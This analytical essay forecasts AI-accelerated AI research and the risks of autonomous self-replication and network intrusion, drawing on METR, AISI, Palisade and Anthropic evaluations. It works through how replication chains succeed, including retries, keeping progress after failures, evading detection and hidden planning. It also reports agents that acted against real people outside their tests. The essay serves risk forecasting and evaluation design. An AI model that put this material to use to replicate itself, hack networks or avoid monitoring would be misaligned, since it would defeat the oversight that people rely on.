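Until November, forecasters had little besides surveys to put into these models. METR's study of Anthropic then gave them a measurement, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and including three unreleased models that score above anything public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

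METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

The unreleased models matter a lot because, as thezvi points out, the public models alone are compatible with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, its largest family of models, and no other change in the rate of progress. Such a jump would be weak evidence about future progress, because a company can't introduce a much larger model every few months. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If 80% of that smaller acceleration came from AI, the AI-driven pace would be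 about 1.5 times the old one. This is one forum comment with charts drawn by Claude, but the alternative it describes is worth keeping in mind.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) recounts other doubts that METR raised itself. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR wasn't confident in its finding that there was no major bottleneck, and its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Employees had said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

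Anthropic had previously reported less acceleration. Its safety policy sets a threshold of progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. By early November, it said in a filing for a share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as quoted in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it.

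The disagreement is partly about the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the *fastest* sustained earlier rate. If that rate was only 10% above METR's average, METR's 1.9x becomes 1.7x, still some way below the threshold. Anthropic's earlier published estimates were also lower than METR's, at least 1.5x with Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7x with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR attributes the gap between its 1.9x and Anthropic's 1.7x to the unreleased models, so the three estimates shouldn't be read as a trend.

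A 1.7x acceleration of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of people's work, because progress also depends on computing power. In Kwa's model, research output grows with labour raised to a power between about 0.1 and 0.35. At constant computing power, a 1.7-fold rise in output therefore needs 4.6 times as much effective labour with the highest exponent and about 12 times as much with one in the middle of the range. If the labour speed-up is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of work AI does, AI would already be doing 78% or 92% of the work, far above the 25% to 50% that Kwa guessed for January.

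The 12x matches what Anthropic's employees said on Slack, but this does little to confirm it, since the exponent is an educated guess. It also fits badly with METR's account of how Anthropic works, in which AI mostly assists people and makes few fully autonomous contributions. Labour may count for more than Kwa assumed, or AI may already help researchers choose better experiments and so get more from the same computing power, which Kwa's formula leaves out. The simplest explanation is that the real acceleration due to AI is smaller than 1.7x. Anyone building a forecast on METR's figure needs to explain this mismatch, and the redactions make that hard.

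### The November revision

The AI Futures Project accepted the 1.7x figure and changed its forecast within a week. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all considered it likely to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on the update.

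They used several methods, most of them simple extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extending the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
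| Runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7x acceleration | February 2027 |

None of these starts from a time horizon. The project had based its forecasts on time horizons a year earlier, and it moved away from them just as it became much more confident in an early date.

The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the model runs that showed an acceleration of 1.7x in November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the chance of at least that much acceleration was below 4% under the model. The remaining runs therefore use extreme combinations of parameters, and if the chance was so low because the model's structure is wrong, those runs will be wrong as well. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May, the dates got later.

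A forecaster also shouldn't treat 1.7x as known. Someone who fully trusted the August model, and thought METR's result was four times as likely if the acceleration was real as if it wasn't, would raise their probability of a real 1.7x from 4% to about 14%. Nobody should trust the model that much, and the project was right to let the measurement count against it. But the calculation shows how much the November revision depends on believing a heavily redacted estimate over a model that its builders had described as improved only three months before.

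The project's record on its own scenario is more reassuring about its forecasts of speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, and later revised this to about 75%. In August, the project calculated that continuing at 75% would bring the automated coder in mid-2027, while Kokotajlo thought that 60% would mean early 2028. These figures suggest that the group has tended to expect progress too soon, but that the error makes little difference over a year or two.

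### Whether the acceleration compounds

The most alarming forecasts assume that each speedup in AI research leads to further speedups. Cotra's essay notes that a naive extrapolation with compounding implies superintelligence within a year. A toy calculation gives the same answer. METR found that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in the year to October 2026. Suppose that every further two years' worth doubles the pace again. The next two years' worth would then take six months, the following two years' worth three months, and so on, for a total of twelve months.

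The result depends on the pace doubling with each instalment. If each instalment raises the pace by only half, the same series adds up to 24 months. If better algorithms get harder to find as fast as AI speeds up the search, the pace stays at twice the old rate and there is no explosion. Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes the loop by assuming that only computing power for experiments drives research. METR's finding that training compute didn't cause the acceleration is some evidence against that model, though Anthropic may also have put more computing power into experiments.

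The next few index scores should help distinguish these cases. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year. In the six months to April 2027, it will gain about 29 points if the loop is as strong as the toy calculation assumes, or about 15 if the acceleration was a one-time change of pace.

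## Forecasting autonomous replication and other long-horizon risks

An AI company will hand research over to agents only if most of their attempts succeed, because its staff have to redo whatever fails. A system trying to copy itself beyond human control could do damage by succeeding once in twenty attempts. Autonomous replication, long break-ins to computer networks and other unsupervised tasks can therefore become dangerous at success rates far too low for useful work. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have flagged self-replication as a warning sign because systems that can spread may be harder to control, according to Euronews (2026).

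### One success or most of them

If a system succeeds at a task with probability θ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − θ)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is θ^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with twenty attempts at each, defines both measures. At a 60% success rate, a system has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 7.8% chance of succeeding all five times.

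A system with a 60% chance of passing each of five dependent stages has the same 7.8% chance of finishing all five. This figure understates the danger, and by how much depends on what the system may do after a failure.

| What the system may do | Chance of finishing all five stages |
|---|---|
| Make one attempt | 7.8% |
| Try each stage up to twice | 42% |
| Make ten tries in all, on whichever stage comes next | 83% |
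| Start from the beginning 20 times | 80% |

With two tries at each stage, a stage fails only if both tries fail, so its success rate rises from 60% to 84%, and the chance of passing all five stages is 0.84^5, or about 42%. With one try per stage, a single start has a 7.8% chance of passing all five, so twenty fresh starts give a 1 − (1 − 0.078)^20, or about 80%, chance of at least one success. A system that keeps its progress needs only five successes in ten tries, which gives it about an 83% chance. That is slightly better than twenty fresh starts, which would use about 46 tries on average if the system made them all.

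The 80% figure holds only if failures are independent, and real failures are correlated. Suppose the system always fails in half the situations it might face and succeeds on 15.6% of attempts in the other half. Its average is still 7.8%, but its chance of at least one success in twenty attempts at the same situation is only 48%. If it can succeed in only a tenth of situations, that chance can't rise above 10%, however often it tries. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that an average pass rate doesn't reveal how success varies across tasks.

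However, this reassurance applies mostly to a single target. If the system attempts twenty different situations, the attempts are independent and the figure returns to 80%. The owner of one network might reasonably count on correlated failures, but someone forecasting harm anywhere in the world should count on them less, unless the failures come from a weakness that affects the system in every situation.

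Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that AI agents acted against real people or organisations outside their tests several times in 2026, and that Anthropic found three such incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs.

Failures can also end the attempt for good. If each one carries a chance d that somebody notices and shuts the system down, the chance that it ever succeeds is

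p / (p + d − pd)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. With p at 7.8%, a 10% chance of discovery per failure limits the total to 46%, and a 30% chance limits it to 22%. Getting the same 22% over twenty attempts by making the system less capable would mean cutting its reliability per stage from 60% to 42%. So decent monitoring can be worth as much as a large drop in capability.

### The 10% horizon

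Forecasts of useful automation rely on the 80% horizon, but the 10% horizon is more relevant to harms that need only one success. At a 10% success rate, seven independent attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success, and 22 give a 90% chance.

For a system with a half-life of twelve hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a constant hazard puts the 10% horizon at

12 × ln 0.1 / ln 0.5 ≈ 40 hours

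The Weibull curve with k = 0.6 puts the 10% horizon at 89 hours, and METR's log-logistic curve puts it at about 150. For a system with a forty-hour half-life, roughly GPT-6 Astra's, the 10% horizon would be 133 hours under the exponential curve, 296 under the Weibull and about 500 under the log-logistic. These figures are extrapolations well past the data.

The same falling hazard that delays dependable automation therefore brings forward the harms that need only one success.

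If a system now completes a task of fixed length 10% of the time, its half-life has to grow about tenfold under a constant hazard, or about fiftyfold under the Weibull model, before it completes the task 80% of the time. If the half-life doubles every 3.6 months, that takes about 12 or 20 months, respectively. Someone who waits for agents to become good employees before worrying about equally long harmful tasks would be a year or two late, at least where nobody is defending against the harm.

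### AISI's replication and network tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that measure abilities a system would need to replicate itself. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

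That 60% is an average over tasks, so it can't be used as the success rate for every stage of the five-stage chain. If three stages always succeeded and two always failed, the average would also be 60%, but the chain would never finish. If the stages are independent and their success rates average 60%, a single attempt succeeds at most 7.8% of the time, and less often if the rates differ. The results were uneven: the strongest models did best on simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

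A second AISI test, The Last Ones, simulates a complete 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

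AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts in May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Success in 3 of 10 attempts corresponds to a reliability of about 96.3% per step, and 6 of 10 to 98.4%. But with only ten attempts, the 95% intervals for the success rates are 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, so chance could explain much of the improvement.

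A model that succeeds 30% of the time is too unreliable to delegate the job to, but it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alerts, so they could retry without consequence, which might not be possible on a real network.

In December AISI reported results on Zero Energy, a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs, which puts its true success rate on this test above 78% with 95% confidence. AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break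 into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The result has large caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network was small and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

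For a forecaster, the most worrying part is how quickly the success rate changed. Among the models tested, it went from zero to 100% of completed runs, with no model at an intermediate rate. Runs are also cheap to repeat. Help Net Security gives a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, so $10,000 would buy about 60.

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, but at 80% reliability. It can't use its suite to estimate a 10% horizon for the newest models, because that requires tasks that a model nearly always fails. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

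### Replication from end to end

Copying files to another place has probably always been an easy part of autonomous replication. Researchers at Fudan University gave two older models, from Meta and Alibaba, suitable tools and told them to replicate. The Meta model produced a working copy in five of ten trials and the Alibaba model in nine, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*.

Palisade Research, a security laboratory, made the test harder by requiring agents to break into a remote computer first. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% in a year. The target computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Models such as Claude and GPT couldn't reach their own parameters, so they installed a copy of an open model. The 81% success rate is good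 evidence about break-ins and installation, but doesn't show that those models could copy their own parameters out of their developers' data centres.

Palisade then simulated what would happen if copies kept making copies with an unlimited supply of such targets, and got 13,000 copies in twelve hours, a doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit, and the result depends mostly on the assumption of unlimited weak targets with powerful enough hardware.

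Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at Anthropic, studied a slower kind of replication in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They tested whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Of the replication evidence, this result comes closest to a pure depth problem, in which a model performs each step reliably but can't reliably complete the whole chain.

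GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole replication sequence, though in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match them by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. They expect the number of copies to double over days. At two days per doubling, reaching 13,000 copies would take about four weeks, which is slow enough for people to intervene, though Zhou and Freeman note that there would be no central place to switch the system off.

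### What deeper reasoning doesn't supply

A replicating system would also need things that don't come from reasoning. It would have to buy or otherwise obtain access to hardware large enough to run on, and avoid notice throughout. If it tried to buy access, it would face identity checks from banks and cloud providers.

RepliBench suggests that getting money and computing power is the easier part of autonomous replication, while security experts name computing resources among the main obstacles. The two assessments likely differ because simplified tests remove many of the difficulties that make these stages hard in practice. A good planner might well find a way to earn money online, but passing an identity check depends on what other people accept, and they can change the rules after the first fraud.

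Model size is a separate obstacle to replication. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who thinks replication by something as powerful as Mythos isn't currently feasible because of the resources it would need. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would attract attention. He also compares the test environments to "soft jelly".

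These objections are strong for the largest models and weaker for small ones. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with nine billion parameters got itself or a similar model running on eight of nine types of hardware. So for now, the models that reason best are the hardest to host, while small models still make mistakes over long sequences. Forecasters should track how fast small models catch up, since that would make reliable reasoning easier to host even if the largest models stopped improving.

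Whether a system avoids notice depends at least as much on whether anyone is monitoring it as on how well it reasons. Better reasoning helps because a careful system makes fewer conspicuous mistakes, and a system that plans without writing its plans down leaves its overseers less to read.

A forecast also needs an estimate of how likely a system is to try to replicate, which the success rates above don't measure. The Fudan models replicated because researchers told them to, and as of its trends report, AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

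Suppose three of the five stages are technical and the other two, such as passing an identity check and escaping notice, each succeed 20% of the time however well the system reasons. If each technical stage succeeds 60% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.9% of the time. Perfect reasoning would raise this only to 4%. But if attempts were independent, twenty attempts at 4% would still have a 56% chance of at least one success, so the two non-technical stages lower the risk without removing it.

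### Estimating the whole from its stages

Letting a model try the full sequence with real money and real victims would be irresponsible, and if success is rare, even a safe simulation might need thousands of runs to produce a single success. Evaluators therefore use the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024. They divide a task into ordered milestones, run the agent several times from a prepared state at the start of each, and combine the results into an estimate for the whole task.

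Two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones in one task. Phuong and colleagues put the upper limit on the chance of completing that task in one attempt at below 1 in 2,700. That is a strong claim to base on forty failures, and it comes from multiplying success rates across the milestones. Ten failures at a single milestone are consistent with a success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

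Multiplying can also mislead, because milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) recounts this 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues. It also notes that a prepared state may differ from the state an agent would reach by itself, and that the listed milestones may not be the only route to the goal. Evaluators who overlook these problems will tend to judge a system safer than it is.

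A shared cause behind success at every stage also raises the chance of completing the whole chain. If one hidden fact about the situation decides whether the agent gets through, and that fact is favorable 60% of the time, the five-stage chain succeeds 60% of the time, rather than the 7.8% expected if the stages were independent. Correlation across stages therefore raises the estimated chance that a single attempt succeeds, while correlation across attempts lowers the estimated chance of at least one success. A forecaster who corrects only for correlation across attempts will get an estimate that is too low.

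*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the method by replacing direct tests of each stage with estimates based on benchmarks. Given a prompt containing the hardest benchmark task that a model solves consistently, an estimator gives a plausible success rate for a real step, with a minimum and a maximum. This allows estimates for stages that nobody can test, but errors in the estimates multiply across stages. If five stages each succeed 60% of the time but are estimated at 50%, the estimate for the whole chain is 3.1%, too low by a factor of 2.5.

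Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead asked what a record of failures implies about many attempts. Their answer depends on what a failure erases. Let B be the number of tries, each at one milestone, k the number of milestones, and p the chance of success on each try. When success is rare, the chance of finishing is approximately

B × p^k, if every failure sends the system back to the start

(B × p)^k / k!, if the system keeps every milestone it has passed

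With four milestones, 100 tries and p = 5%, the system finishes about 0.06% of the time if failures erase everything. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in 100 tries, and it finishes about 74% of the time. (The second formula no longer works at that point, so the 74% comes from the binomial distribution.)

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to the Gemini record. From the forty failures, they could conclude with 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of finishing would stay below 1% for 169 to 185 tries if each failure erases all progress, but for only 10 tries if the agent keeps its progress. These figures depend on two assumptions that can't be checked with the tests: that testing from prepared states doesn't understate what the agent can do in deployment, and that the agent doesn't improve between attempts.

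Replication would probably lie between the two cases, because a system would keep the money it had already obtained but could lose nearly everything if a defender discovered it. An evaluator who reports only the 169 is assuming that the system can't save its progress, and should say so or report both numbers.

### Which warning thresholds the evidence supports

Several thresholds that would once have seemed far off are already behind us, but only under forgiving test conditions.

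| Threshold | Status |
|---|---|
| Success on most simplified replication tasks, taken one at a time | Reached by summer 2025 on 11 of RepliBench's 20 |
| At least one success in ten on a long, undefended network attack | Reached in April 2026 |
| Replication from end to end against weak targets | Reached by May 2026 |
| Success against a hardened network that nobody is actively defending | Reported in December 2026 |
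| Replication from end to end by a small model on ordinary devices | Anthropic's forecast is around the end of 2026, or soon after |
| Replication with payment, identity checks and active defenders included | No published result |

The evidence supports acting on the first success in a whole-task test rather than waiting for a 50% success rate. Partial progress is an even better early sign. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, got through half the steps of The Last Ones on average, about two months before the first full completion. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the same test by nine milestones, which makes partial progress visible. When stages are tested separately, the weakest stage is a better signal than the average.

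Task length in human hours doesn't support a single time horizon at which autonomous replication becomes possible, because it leaves out identity checks, defenders and the size of the model. A forecaster can still treat a rising horizon as a reason to rerun tests of the whole replication task sooner.

Showing that a model can't do a task takes more runs than showing that it can. At 95% confidence, ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of 26%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 straight failures. At $168 a run, that would cost roughly $50,000, perhaps more if failed runs last longer. Any company training a leading model could afford this.
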